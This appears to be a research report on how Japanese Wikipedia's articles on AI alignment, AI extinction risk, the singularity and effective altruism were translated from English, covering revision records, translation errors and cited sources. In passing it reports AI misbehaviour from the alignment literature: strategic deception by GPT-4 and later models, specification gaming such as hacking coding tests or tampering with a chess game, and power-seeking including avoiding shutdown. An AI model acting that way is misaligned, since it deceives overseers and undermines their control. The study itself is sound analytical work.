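# Japanese Wikipedia on AI alignment, existential risk, the singularity and effective altruism

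## Japanese Wikipedia and how articles are translated into it

Japanese Wikipedia (ウィキペディア日本語版), the volunteer-written Japanese edition of Wikipedia, opened in May 2001, four months after the English edition. In early December 2026 it had 1,531,608 articles and 22,792 active contributors. As of late 2024, only the English edition drew more visits. Four of its articles cover AI alignment, human extinction through AI, the technological singularity and effective altruism. Most of the literature on these subjects is in English, so each article could be a translation of its English counterpart, an original text by Japanese editors, or a mixture of the two.

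| Japanese title | Literal meaning | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIアライメント | "AI alignment", with the English word spelled out in Japanese characters | The research field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend |
| 汎用人工知能による人類滅亡のリスク | "Risk of human extinction caused by artificial general intelligence" | The danger that an AI able to match people across most intellectual work could end humanity |
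| 技術的特異点 | "Technical singular point" | A hypothesised point after which technical progress, driven by AI that improves itself, escapes human control or prediction |
| 効果的利他主義 | "Effective altruism" | A movement that uses evidence and reason to find how to help others most |

The singularity is also called by the loanword シンギュラリティ. The second article's subject is part of what English-speaking writers call existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an irreversible catastrophe for humanity, but its Japanese title refers only to extinction. A related article, 人類の絶滅 ("extinction of humankind"), covers human extinction in general.

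### A separate encyclopedia

Wikipedia's language editions are separate projects, as harjit.moe's *A briefing on Wikipedia, copyright and common misconceptions*, a volunteer editor's personal page, explains. Each has its own editors, administrators, policies and deletion debates. Text from one edition appears in another only when somebody chooses to translate it.

The English edition has 7,274,229 articles and 252,465 active contributors. The Japanese edition has about a fifth as many articles and about an eleventh as many active contributors, which is roughly 67 articles per active contributor, against 29 in English. The ratio is crude because editors do not divide articles evenly, but it suggests that a Japanese article on a specialised subject can easily go a long time without a substantial edit. Updates on a fast-moving field like AI may be slower still, because the Japanese community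 stresses that Wikipedia is not a news bulletin and discourages edits about current events.

Many people edit Japanese Wikipedia without an account, more than in other large editions, so an article's edit history often doesn't identify its main author. Administrators, the volunteers who can delete pages and block users, make up about 0.17 per cent of active editors, among the lowest shares of any edition.

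By one count, about 674,500 articles exist only in Japanese. That would be about 44 per cent of the December 2026 total, though the count may be older than the total. Many of these articles concern Japanese popular culture. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, showed a slide at a 2009 conference according to which "barely 20 percent" of the edition's articles were about anything else. The remaining 56 per cent or so have a counterpart in at least one other language, though not necessarily English. These articles aren't necessarily translations, since two communities can write about the same subject independently.

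Wikipedia's language editions can also write about the same subject very differently. In 2019 Karl Gustafsson of Stockholm University compared Chinese and Japanese Wikipedia articles on the war between the two countries, and found that the opening paragraph of the Japanese article on the Nanjing Massacre cast doubt on the details of the event. Wartime history is an extreme case, and AI alignment is unlikely to be as contentious, but the example is a reason to compare the texts before assuming that two articles on one subject give readers the same account.

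### Revisions and diffs

Each time someone edits an article, Wikipedia's software saves a new version, called a revision, and records its number, date and editor. The editor can add an edit summary, a line describing the change. The article's history page lists every revision and any edit summary. A diff is a page that shows two revisions side by side and marks what the later one removed and added.

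Wikipedia's *「AIアライメント」の版間の差分* ("Difference between revisions of 'AI alignment'") compares a short and a long version of the alignment article, which editors rewrote in 2023. Both versions mention Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who warned early on about machines with the wrong purposes. The short version describes him as an information scientist who proposed the original idea "in the 1960s" and spells his first name ノーベルト ("Nōberuto"). The long version uses ノーバート ("Nōbāto"), which is closer to the English pronunciation. It also calls him a pioneer of AI, gives the year as 1960, and adds a quotation with a footnote to its source, an article in *Science*.

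The diff on the same page combines several edits. According to a line near the top, two revisions by two users lie between the versions shown, so it would be a mistake to attribute every difference to one editor. The only summary line on the page is "no edit summary". If an editor credited the English article in one of the hidden revisions, the credit would not appear here, so its absence is not evidence that the editor failed to give it.

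### How editors make and mark a translation

Anyone may translate a Wikipedia article because contributors license their text under Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike 4.0 and, for most text, also under the GNU Free Documentation License. Contributors keep their copyright but allow anyone who credits them to copy and adapt the text.

A translation is legally a derivative work, a new work based on someone else's, so the condition applies in full. A 2024 version of English Wikipedia's guideline on copying within Wikipedia explains how to meet it. The history page lists who edited an article but doesn't show where text originally came from, so the translator has to name and link to the source article in the edit summary, ideally in the very first edit. The link is enough because the source article's history lists its authors. A notice on the translation's talk page, where editors discuss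 the article, can supplement this credit but cannot replace it.

Japanese Wikipedia requires the edit summary to identify both the source article and its date, and editors delete translated articles that lack this credit. English Wikipedia has a comparable policy, but its editors enforce it loosely. Under its guideline, pages with uncredited text do not normally need to be deleted, because an editor can add the credit later through a "dummy edit", which changes nothing of substance and is made only to leave a summary.

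The stricter rule helps anyone trying to trace where an article came from, because a dated credit identifies both the source and the version the translator used. With so few administrators, though, some uncredited translations have probably gone unnoticed. A larger gap is that the English guideline requires no credit from an editor who rewrites the content in their own words or copies only the citations. If Japanese editors read the licence the same way, someone could take an English article's outline and footnotes, write new sentences around them, and not record the source in the article's history. So although a credit is good evidence of translation, its absence is weak evidence that an article was written independently.

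Some articles also carry a notice asking readers to expand them from their English counterparts. Editors often put it on stubs, which are very short articles awaiting expansion. The short version of the alignment article shown in Wikipedia's diff has this notice, dated July 2023 and giving the English title "AI alignment". The notice alone does not show that anyone expanded the article from the English one.

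The other mark is the interlanguage link. When a Japanese article mentions something that has no Japanese article, an editor can link the term to another edition. Readers see the Japanese name followed by a tag such as (英語版), "English version". In Wikipedia's *ウィキペディアからの盗用* ("Plagiarism from Wikipedia"), for instance, the tag follows the name of the plagiarism-detection service Turnitin. The long version of the alignment article has many such links to English, including those for AI safety, the wider field to which alignment belongs, and instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals will tend to seek the same intermediate ones. A large number of these links suggests that a text was translated from English, because an editor writing from Japanese sources would be less likely to use so many terms that Japanese Wikipedia does not cover. The links are not proof,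 since an editor may add them to any article.

Rules on machine translation also differ by edition. Wikipedia's guideline on LLM translation allows text translated by large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, into English articles only after a person skilled in both languages has reviewed it. The guideline does not apply to translations from English into other languages.

*Assessing the impact of translation guidelines in Wikipedia* (Gongora Goloubintseff, 2022) compared the written translation guidelines of the Spanish, French, Dutch and Swedish Wikipedia communities and drew on interviews with 16 experienced translators. The guidelines differed slightly but tangibly, and the translators tended to give more weight to Wikipedia-wide editing policies than to local advice on translating. The paper concludes that translation and editing form a continuum. The interview sample was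 small and the guidelines studied did not include Japanese ones, so the findings apply to Japanese Wikipedia only by analogy. If the findings do hold there, its articles can't always be neatly divided into translations and originals, because a translator may cut, add and rearrange material from the start, and later editors will treat the result like any other article.

### Why a translation stands still

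Once the translator saves the page, the software does not copy later English edits into the Japanese article or notify Japanese editors of them. If English editors correct an error or add a section, the Japanese article stays as it was until somebody notices and translates the change.

Footnotes can help show when an article was copied from English Wikipedia, because they often include the date an editor last opened the cited page. In the opening of the long alignment article, the latest such date is 4 May 2023, for a *Forbes* report about the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. If that footnote was carried over from the English article, the translation used a version from that day or later.

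A translation also preserves the choices of the people who wrote the source, and some contributors to the English article on alignment were specialists. The post *wikipedia as an introduction to the alignment problem*, on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers in the field, lists Richard Ngo, Mantas Mazeika and Gavin Leech among the contributors, as well as Thomas Woodside and Sidney Hough of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. The forum's community gave extensive feedback, and the article had about 20,000 unique readers in the month before the post. A Japanese editor who translates the article carries over both expert knowledge and one research community's view of which problems matter.

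### What the evidence can show

Revision records show when an article changed and by how much, and a credit in an edit summary can identify the source of the new text. Judging how closely the Japanese follows the English requires comparing versions of the two articles from the same date. Otherwise, a paragraph that English editors added in 2025 would look like one that a translator had left out in 2023. The comparison can show which claims the translator kept, softened, dropped or added.

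Reference lists show whose work an article relies on. But translators usually copy the footnotes along with the text, so an English-language source in a Japanese article is poor evidence that any Japanese editor read it. A Japanese-language source is more informative, because English articles seldom cite Japanese sources.

Many outside websites keep copies of Wikipedia pages. Each copy shows only the version from the day somebody made it, and the live article may have changed since.

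## What the revision records show

AIアライメント has the fullest record of the four articles. Wikipedia's diff compares revision 95908112, a stub from July 2023, with revision 96255956, saved on 3 August 2023. Between the two, Japanese editors replaced all of the stub's prose with a text that has 132 numbered references and eight explanatory notes.

### The stub of July 2023

The three-sentence stub opened with three names for its subject: 人工知能の制御問題 ("the AI control problem"), AIの調教技術 (roughly "techniques for taming AI") and AIアライメント ("AI alignment"). 調教 is the word for breaking in a horse or training a circus animal. The stub defined alignment as all the techniques for controlling AI well, so that it does not run out of control (暴走) and harm people. According to its last sentence, research lapsed for a time after Wiener, and interest returned as people argued more about the safety of AI, for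 instance in self-driving cars.

The stub's idea of alignment is narrower than the August text's. The stub is about AI that runs out of control, while the August text also covers systems that do just what their designers set them to do. For example, it includes social media feeds that companies optimise for clicks, which make money and leave users addicted. A reader who knew only the stub would have little reason to call these feeds an alignment problem.

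The stub's wording seems to be a Japanese editor's own, but its single reference probably came from English Wikipedia. It cites *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, and links to an archived copy of the publisher's page from 15 July 2022. The August text cites the book with a link to the same archived copy, with dates in English format. The stub gives 6 July 2023 as the access date, so the editor probably copied the English footnote and updated the date.

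### From stub to full article

Four footnotes in the August text give 17 July 2023 as the date of access, the latest in the text. They cite a list of AI systems that gamed their instructions, a UN report, a translation of Chinese ethical guidelines for AI, and Britain's national AI strategy. The translator may have added the dates where the English footnotes had none. If an English editor added them instead, the translator worked from an English version of 17 July or later. Either way, the Japanese text was finished between 17 July and 3 August.

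The text was also added in bulk, with only three saves separating the stub from the full article, counting the two hidden revisions. That proves little by itself, since an editor can write a long article offline and paste it in, but an article that volunteers build together on the site normally takes many more edits.

### Traces of the English text

The best evidence of translation is the maintenance tags, which Wikipedia editors use to flag weak passages. The August text has three tags dated May 2023, two for clarification and one for a missing citation. The Japanese article was only three sentences long in July, so no Japanese editor could have flagged those passages in May. Somebody flagged them in the English article, and the translator copied the tags along with the text.

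The two clarification tags stem from an English editor's complaint that "exploit" implies deliberate deviousness, but that word is not in the Japanese. One passage uses 学習する, "learn", and the other uses 利用する, "make use of", so a Japanese reader sees only 要説明, "explanation needed", after a fairly neutral verb.

The translator also left English phrases in hidden comments, which appear only in the page's source code. "User addiction" follows the Japanese for "addicted users", and "instrumental convergence" follows 手段的収束. A third comment contains a whole English sentence on the difference between misaligned and incompetent AI, directly after its Japanese version. The translator probably kept these to check the wording later.

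Other leftovers are in plain view:

- Some footnotes mix the two languages, as in "September 12, 2022閲覧" ("accessed September 12, 2022"). One keeps an English sentence about the 1,797 researchers who signed the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines from 2017.
- The text directs readers to a video "at upper right" of an AI that crashes a racing boat over and over to collect points, and to another of a simulated robot hand that only pretends to grasp a ball. Neither plays on the Japanese page, which has links to English Wikipedia instead.
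- A cross-reference promises a discussion of deception in the next section. That section is about agents that can tamper with the computers they run on, and does not discuss deception.

The interlanguage links fit the same explanation. Wikipedia's August text names 17 computer scientists who have pointed out risks from misaligned AI. Ten of the names link to English Wikipedia, including those of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind.

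A February 2024 copy of English Wikipedia's *AI alignment* lists three other subfields of AI safety, five research challenges and ten connected fields. The Japanese text of August 2023 has the same 18 items in the same order, including the brackets in "(adversarial) robustness". Although this English copy is later, the May tags leave little doubt that the English text came first.

### Who wrote the English article

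The alignment researchers and Center for AI Safety staff who helped write the English article announced the effort on Wikipedia and shared public drafts so other editors could comment and contribute. They also wrote on the Alignment Forum that translations "would likely be impactful". The Japanese translator may have seen that remark, or may have been responding to the stub's request for expansion from English.

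Two of the named contributors also co-wrote papers cited in the footnotes. The August text cites Richard Ngo's paper for the distinction between outer alignment (specifying the right goal) and inner alignment (getting the system to adopt it). It cites Thomas Woodside's as evidence of power-seeking in language models (a tendency to gain resources and influence because these help with most goals). A Japanese reader has no easy way of knowing that some of the people who described the field also work in it, though some overlap is hard to avoid in a field this small, and other editors may have added the citations.

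Some English editors were unhappy with the result. Besides the May 2023 tags, the article had a banner for questionable writing style by 2026.

### Whether the translation kept up

According to the Japanese text of 3 August 2023, current AI systems still lack long-term planning and situational awareness, which it explains as an understanding of changes in their environment. The footnote cites a July 2022 report by Stanford researchers, so the claim was already a year old when it reached Japanese readers. The same version also reports that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had shown it could deceive people strategically, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that current systems lack long-term planning.

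English editors have since changed the sentence. By 2026 it described planning and situational awareness as "limited" and added that large efforts were under way to improve them. As a description of AI in December 2026 the Japanese sentence is wrong, and the English one is too cautious. The record of the Japanese article stops at 3 August 2023, so editors may have corrected it since. Anyone updating that version from the English would have had a good deal to do:

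| Topic | Japanese text, 3 August 2023 | English text, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning and situational awareness | Still missing | Still limited, with large efforts to change this |
| Systems that game their instructions | The racing boat, the robot hand, and chatbots that make up convincing explanations | The racing boat, OpenAI models that planned to hack their coding tests, and models that tampered with a chess game |
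| Strategic deception | GPT-4 | Research from 2024 on OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3 |
| Commercial pressure | A fatal self-driving car accident in 2018 | The same accident, and lawsuits over a version of ChatGPT that encouraged suicide in some users |
| The 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI | Title only, in a list of related topics | Quoted in the main text |

English editors have removed material too. The 2026 introduction no longer lists the other subfields of AI safety or the five research challenges, and the article no longer names the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber among those who have warned about misaligned AI.

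One footnote quotes a 2016 television interview in which the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton saw no need to worry for the next five to ten years. The Japanese text adds in brackets that this means 2021 to 2026, which is now almost over.

### Effective altruism and the remaining articles

The record for 効果的利他主義 is a single version, dated 10 March 2024. The opening footnotes on Wikipedia's page include explanations in English. One introduces a source with the words "The quoted definition is endorsed by a number of organizations". Another discusses which authors use the term "effective altruists". An editor writing in Japanese would have no reason to write these in English, so at least this part of the article almost certainly came from English Wikipedia.

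The footnote on the definition also helps to date the borrowing, because it gives an access date of 3 December 2021. If the translator copied that date from the English article, they used a version from that day or later and finished by 10 March 2024. The Japanese article could be older, since editors may have added the passage to an existing text.

In December 2021, WikiProject Effective Altruism, a group of volunteers who coordinated English Wikipedia's coverage of the movement, was trying to raise the main article to "good article" status, which requires a review by another editor. Eleven of the 22 people on its list of participants signed up that month, six of them on the 3rd. Somebody opened the source in the Japanese footnote on the same day. This may be a coincidence, but the date suggests that the opening of the Japanese article derives from the text these volunteers were revising,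 or from a later version of it.

The project covered much more than charity. Its example pages included a category of 33 pages on existential risk from artificial general intelligence, and "AI control problem", one of the names the Japanese stub gave for alignment. Several participants were openly sympathetic to effective altruism. One signed as a member of Princeton's effective altruism group, and another wrote "I am an EA". Even so, the project told editors not to treat self-published material from the Effective Altruism Forum or 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within the movement, as independent and reliable.

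It also urged them to choose their work carefully, saying that improving some articles could be a thousand times more valuable to society than improving others. Language was one of the five factors it told them to weigh, alongside page views, audience, topic and room for improvement. The page shows no sign that the project organised any translation into Japanese.

By May 2024 a notice at the top described the project as probably inactive. The project had rated 232 articles for quality. Of these, 121 were in class C, which means useful to a casual reader but with major gaps, and five were stubs. A Japanese editor translating an article in this area would therefore often start from an incomplete text.

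No dated copy or revision history was available for 技術的特異点 or 汎用人工知能による人類滅亡のリスク, so their creation dates, main rewrites and disputes are unknown. The extinction article probably existed by 3 August 2023, because the alignment article linked to it on that date under its Japanese title, with no fallback to English. The translator supplied an English fallback for dozens of other subjects.

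## How the Japanese texts compare with the English

AIアライメント is the only one of the four articles with full Japanese and English copies close enough in date to compare line by line. The Japanese text is from 3 August 2023 and the English copy is from May 2023. For the other three, the titles are the main evidence of wording.

The translator seems to have used an English version slightly later than the May copy. The May introduction warns that proxy goals, the easier stand-ins that designers use for what they want, "may omit some desired constraints". The Japanese introduction gives an example of a proxy goal, winning human approval, and adds the danger of rewarding a system that merely looks aligned. Both points appear in the English introduction of February 2024. But that later copy also refers to "many of the most-cited AI scientists" and names Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart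 Russell, while the Japanese refers only to "leading" computer scientists and names only Hinton and Russell, as the May copy does.

Some differences from the May copy probably come from edits to the English text. It is safer to attribute a difference to the translator where both English copies agree with each other but not with the Japanese, or where the Japanese makes no sense on its own.

### Structure and additions

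The main text has the same 15 headings in each language, in the same order, from the alignment problem to public policy. Most paragraphs match sentence by sentence. The policy section even follows the English in putting the UN, China and Britain in September 2021 before the United States in March 2021. Japan doesn't appear, although it chaired the G7 in 2023. A Japanese editor writing about governments and AI from scratch would be unlikely to leave it out.

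The translator added help for readers. 欺瞞, a fairly literary word for deception, is followed by its pronunciation and a plain definition, "deceiving people". In brackets, the translator explains an AI agent as "a being with its own initiative" and planning as working out strategies and sequences of actions. None of these glosses is in the May English. The translator also kept many technical terms in English beside the Japanese, such as "scalable oversight" and "goal misgeneralization", so readers who find the Japanese obscure can at least look up the original.

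The terminology is less careful. The text links twice to the English article on domain adaptation, with the term translated as ドメイン適応 in one link and 分野適応 in the other. Capability control is AI能力制御 in the introduction and AI能力調整 ("capability adjustment") in the list of related topics. The translator apparently worked without a fixed glossary. Such inconsistency is common in machine translation, but people also produce it in long texts, so it doesn't show which method the translator used.

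### "Alignment" and other terms

The title transliterates "alignment" as アライメント, which many Japanese people know from wheel alignment on cars. The translator used 整合 for "aligned", an ordinary word for consistency, as between two sets of data. The English words "alignment", "aligned" and "misaligned" share a root, but Japanese readers have to connect a loanword for the field with an unrelated word for the property. The introduction helps by putting "aligned AI system" in brackets after the Japanese.

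The translation of "misaligned" varies more. It is usually 整合しない or 整合を欠いた ("lacking consistency"), but the word for a recommendation system's misalignment with its users is 乖離 ("divergence"). Two explanatory notes on Russell's book *Human Compatible* translate the same English phrase about misaligned AI, once as 誤ったAI ("mistaken AI") and once as ずれたAI ("AI that is off"). A reader could easily take "mistaken AI" to mean a system that gets its facts wrong.

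Other terms changed meaning on the way into Japanese Wikipedia:

| English, May 2023 | Japanese, 3 August 2023 | What the Japanese means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distribution shift | 位相シフト | Phase shift, as of a wave |
| Human interests | 人間の興味 | What people find interesting |
| Advanced misaligned AI | 高度に整合を欠いたAI | Highly misaligned AI |
| Polarization | 偏向 | Bias or slant |
| Public policy | 社会政策 | Social policy, usually welfare and labour |

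The Japanese article translates "distribution shift" as 位相シフト, but the usual term is 分布シフト. A distribution shift happens when a system meets situations unlike those in its training data. Both versions illustrate it with the human taste for sugar, which was useful to our ancestors and now leads to overeating. Japanese readers can work out the idea from this example, but the term 位相シフト won't help them find anything else about it. The translator rendered "data distributions" correctly in the introduction, as データの分布.

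The Japanese translation of "advanced misaligned AI" is more troublesome because it is in a heading. The English phrase refers to advanced systems whose goals are wrong, perhaps only slightly. In Japanese, "advanced" has become "highly" and describes the misalignment. This makes the danger seem to come from severely misaligned systems, whereas much of the article's argument is that a small flaw in a goal matters more as the system becomes more capable.

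The definition of misalignment has a similar problem. In the May English version, a misaligned system "is competent at advancing some objectives, but not the intended ones". In the Japanese, the system can achieve some of its goals but not 残りの目標, "the remaining goals", which loses the point that the objectives it advances are the wrong ones. The February 2024 English introduction also has "but not the intended ones", so a short-lived edit to the English probably doesn't explain the difference.

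An explanatory note attached to the definition should have prevented the confusion. According to the English note, researchers have formalised the difference between misaligned and incompetent AI "in certain contexts". The Japanese note has no equivalent of "formalised", so the difference seems to exist only in certain situations.

The Japanese account of goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere, also contains a slip. The English text explains that good behaviour in training may be "compatible with multiple learned goals", so designers cannot tell from the behaviour which goal the system has learned. In the Japanese text, the learned and desired goals differ and may "combine" (組み合わさる). The next sentence correctly explains that the problem appears only in new situations, so a reader can follow what happens but would struggle to see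 why.

### Power-seeking and the missing "not"

The translator rendered "power-seeking" as 能力追求, "pursuit of ability". 能力 means the kind of ability an exam measures. The word for power over other people is 権力, and 力 is a broader word for power.

The surrounding text partly clarifies what "power-seeking" means. It lists what a power-seeking system might do, such as acquiring money and computing power, copying itself and avoiding being switched off, and it explains that agents with more 力 ("power") reach their goals more easily. But the article translates the "power" in "power-seeking" as 能力 ("ability"), which is also its word for "capability". In the introduction, "capability control" and "power-seeking" appear in consecutive sentences and both contain 能力, so someone skimming could conclude that the worry is about an AI improving its skills. The translation also makes an illustration's caption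 close to a truism, since it now states that systems would pursue ability because ability helps them achieve their goals.

The worst error reverses the critics' claim in the paragraph on objections. In the English text of May 2023, critics argue that "power-seeking is not inevitable", because people do not always seek power and, when they do, it may only be because of how humans evolved. The Japanese sentence keeps both reasons and adds, in brackets, that the evolutionary reasons for seeking power may not apply to AI systems, a point absent from the May copy. But it ends by saying that the critics "argue that power-seeking is unavoidable" (能力追求は避けられないと主張している).

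This reverses the meaning. The critics now give reasons to doubt that AI will seek power and conclude that it must.

The Japanese for "inevitable" probably caused the slip. 避けられない literally means "cannot be avoided", so "not inevitable" needs a second negation, as in 避けられないわけではない. A translator who saw one "not" in the English and one ない ("not") in the Japanese could easily think the translation was correct.

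An attentive reader might notice the error, because the sentence begins with "however" but gives reasons for the opposite conclusion. The vocabulary makes the error harder to notice. The sentence uses 権力 (power) for what people seek and 能力 (ability) for what machines seek, so readers can no longer see the comparison on which the critics' argument depends.

Three other changes in the same section make the danger seem greater:

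- In English, some researchers argue that advanced planning systems "will seek power over their environment, including over humans". In Japanese the systems will 支配する, "dominate", the environment, humans included. An attempt has become a success.
- The May English describes power-seeking as uncommon as of 2023. The Japanese has only the second half of that sentence, the expectation that it will increase in more advanced systems. An English editor may have cut the first half before the translator saw it.
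- The English compares "hypothetical" power-seeking systems to viruses, because "once released, they cannot be contained". The Japanese lacks "hypothetical", and the translator made viruses the subject of what follows. Read literally, the passage is about how real viruses evolve faster than society can adapt, a process that could end in human extinction.

These errors don't consistently bias the Japanese texts, because "pursuit of ability" makes the same behaviour sound harmless. Most of them occur where the English uses a word with two senses, like "power" or "interests", or a pronoun whose meaning has to be stated explicitly in Japanese.

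### Existential risk

The Japanese alignment text has several expressions for existential risk:

| Japanese | Where it appears | Sense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 実存的リスク | Section heading | "Existential" as in existentialism |
| 存亡の危機 | Main text and explanatory notes | A crisis that decides survival or ruin |
| 存亡リスク | Title of a linked article | Risk to survival |
| 人類存亡リスク | Name of a category | Risk to humanity's survival |
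| 人類滅亡のリスク | Title of the article on AI and extinction | Risk of humanity's extinction |

The heading 実存的リスク is a literal translation of "existential risk", but 実存 is the philosophical term for human existence, as in 実存主義 (existentialism). Someone who read only the heading might therefore expect a discussion of Sartre or the meaning of life. A cross-reference to the article on human extinction, directly below the heading, corrects that impression.

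存亡 is a better translation of "existential". Its two characters mean surviving and perishing, and 存亡の危機 is an established phrase for a threat to the survival of a country or company. However, the phrase changes "risk" to "crisis". The English version of one note on *Human Compatible* describes existential risk from misaligned AI as "a serious concern worth addressing today". The Japanese version calls the crisis of survival that mistaken AI brings to humanity a concern that people *should* address today. The other note has the same English wording, but its translation keeps "worth addressing".

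The word 滅亡 in the Japanese title makes the subject narrower than it is in English. In May 2023 the English article was titled *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence*, and existential risk also covers catastrophes short of extinction. 滅亡 can mean the fall of a dynasty or a state, but applied to 人類 (humankind) it naturally means extinction. The Japanese alignment text lists two possible outcomes of misaligned AI, extinction and 無力化 (the loss of human power). The second includes a future in which people live on under machines they cannot overrule. A reader would not expect that future from the Japanese title, although it is part of the English subject.

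The choice has an advantage too. 人類滅亡 is immediately clear to any Japanese reader, whereas few would know what 実存的リスク meant.

### The singularity and the 2045 problem

The titles of the remaining two articles are close to the English ones. The 特異点 in 技術的特異点 is the term for a singularity in mathematics and physics, such as the one at the centre of a black hole, so the Japanese name keeps the English metaphor.

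Japanese writing of 2014 and 2015 often called the singularity 2045年問題 ("the 2045 problem"), after the year in which the American inventor Ray Kurzweil expected it to happen. The name follows a pattern already familiar from 2000年問題, the Japanese name for the millennium bug. Unlike 技術的特異点 ("technological singularity"), 2045年問題 presents the singularity as a problem with a date, which a country might prepare for or which might pass without incident.

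The English history of those years has a different emphasis. *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* covers the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which argued that superintelligent AI threatens human existence, and the concern that Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates were expressing by 2015. Musk and Gates worried about what such a system would do, regardless of when it arrived.

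### Sceptics and runaway machines

The alignment article gives sceptics little room in either language. The May 2023 text of English Wikipedia names four sceptics (François Chollet, Gary Marcus, Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni), compared with the 17 computer scientists who warn about misaligned AI. It covers the four in one sentence, which reports arguments that AI able to match people is far off, that it would not seek power or would fail to get it, or that aligning it will not be hard. The Japanese article translates this accurately and keeps the same 17 and four names, so the imbalance comes from the English text.

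The translator also kept a long note on whether future systems will plan ahead. It includes the sceptical possibility that most AI will remain short-sighted, and the counter-argument that companies will automate long-term planning because it is useful. The Japanese text therefore still contains some objections, but the missing "not" removed the only explanation of why critics think power-seeking might not happen, so the "critics" seem to agree with everyone else.

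The Japanese text also misrepresents someone on the other side. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on cause and effect, is among the 17 because of a comment on Russell's book. Pearl wrote that the book "made me a convert to Russell's concerns", and added that Russell, unlike "outside alarmists and futurists", is an authority on AI. The translator ran the two sentences together, so in Japanese the outside alarmists and futurists are the converts, and Pearl only praises Russell's expertise. The note no longer shows that Pearl changed his position, which was the reason for quoting him.

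The local and translated texts differ more in the words they use for danger than in their balance of opinion. The locally written stub was about preventing 暴走, or loss of control. The word can describe a bolting horse or a runaway train, and it suggests a machine that has stopped doing what people set it to do. The article on human extinction also lists 汎用人工知能の暴走, "runaway general AI", among man-made causes, but the date of that line is unknown, and it may or may not have been written locally. The translated alignment text does not use 暴走. Its recurring words are 合致 ("agreement"), 整合 and 乖離, which all concern how well a system's goals match people's.

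This comparison covers only one stub and one translation, too little to establish how Japanese editors generally write about AI. The contrast still matters because the two vocabularies suggest different remedies. Better ways to stop a machine would help with a runaway one, but they would help less with one that is working exactly as specified towards the wrong goal.

In a few places the translation again suggests that AI systems disobey. Where the English uses "game their specifications" to describe capable systems, the Japanese uses 破る ("break"). This is nearly the opposite idea, because a system that games its specification follows it to the letter while defeating its purpose, as the racing boat did.

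## What the articles cite

All 132 numbered references in the 3 August 2023 version of the Japanese alignment article are to works in English, including a translation of the Chinese ethical guidelines. Two of the nine numbered notes in the 10 March 2024 version of the effective altruism article cite Japanese sources.

The table counts each numbered reference once, however often the text cites it, and sorts it by the first work it contains. Fourteen of the alignment article's references contain more than one work. The table leaves out the 16 extra works and that article's eight explanatory notes. The effective altruism article has an explanatory note in its numbered list, which the table counts under "other".

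| Kind of source | AIアライメント, 3 August 2023 | 効果的利他主義, 10 March 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research papers | 63 | 1 |
| Books | 11 | 2 |
| News and broadcasts | 24 | 2 |
| AI companies' own pages | 10 | 0 |
| Pages of movements, campaigns and risk institutes | 5 | 2 |
| Official documents and reports | 5 | 0 |
| Blogs, talks and other | 14 | 2 |
| **Total** | **132** | **9** |
| In Japanese | 0 | 2 |
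| Matched to the English article | At least 44 | At least 3 |

The figures in the last row are minimums. Editors can label a footnote in the page's source code to reuse it, and 44 of the labels in the Japanese alignment text also appear in the English text of 2026. Some are obvious, like "Carlsmith2022", but two editors are very unlikely to have independently chosen others, like ":3022" and ":4122". Many footnotes have no label, and English editors had replaced others by 2026. More than two dozen of the Japanese references also link to archived pages saved on 10 February 2023, months before the translation. The actual overlap in August 2023 was probably close to all 132.

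### What the alignment article relies on

Research papers make up nearly half the list. At least 22 of the 63 are cited as preprints, which researchers post online before or without formal publication. Citing preprints is normal in AI research, where a paper can be out of date by the time a journal prints it.

The article cites Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* in 18 passages, more than any other work. It cites Russell and Norvig's textbook in another ten, and its reference list has three entries for the textbook, two of them for the same edition. Together the two books account for about a tenth of the article's footnote markers. The length of the reference list therefore suggests a wider range of opinion than the article draws on.

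Seven of the ten company pages are OpenAI's and three are DeepMind's. The companies' real share is larger because their researchers also wrote many of the papers. For example, the references for the claim that OpenAI and DeepMind have used human feedback to make their language models safer are an OpenAI paper and two news articles. Outsiders often can't test such claims as thoroughly as the company can, but a reader should know that the company is assessing its own work.

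Only five references, under 4 per cent, are to pages of movements or risk institutes:

- two from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology: the Asilomar principles and the 2023 letter calling for a pause in the largest AI training runs
- a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk
- a survey of projects to build general AI, from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute
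- a podcast from 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation within effective altruism

The article cites the podcast for a warning by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that handing decisions to AI could leave the world optimised for whatever is easy to measure, such as profits and clicks. The article attributes the argument to Christiano, and an interview is reasonable evidence of what he thinks, though weaker evidence that he is right.

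But the page count, 5 of 132, understates how much the article owes to people in or near the movement. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, listed in the table as a paper, is the second most used reference, with 12 passages. Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of effective altruist causes. The books include *What We Owe the Future* by William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism. These connections don't make the sources wrong.

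The weakest sources are concentrated in the list of computer scientists who warn about misaligned AI or doubt the danger, which cites 11 of the 14 items under "other". These include a Reddit comment by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a 2009 blog post by Shane Legg and a set of slides by Eric Horvitz. They show that the people named held those views, at least when they wrote, but not how common the views are among computer scientists, which readers are likely to infer from a list of 17 names against four.

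### Japanese editions of the books

The alignment article relies on *Human Compatible* more than on any other book, but it does not name the Japanese edition, which came out in 2021 as AI新生 ("AI reborn"). Two explanatory notes give the English title and the translator's own version, 人間との共存 ("coexistence with humans"), and the footnote cites the American publisher. Someone who searched a library catalogue for the Japanese title in the notes would be unlikely to find the book.

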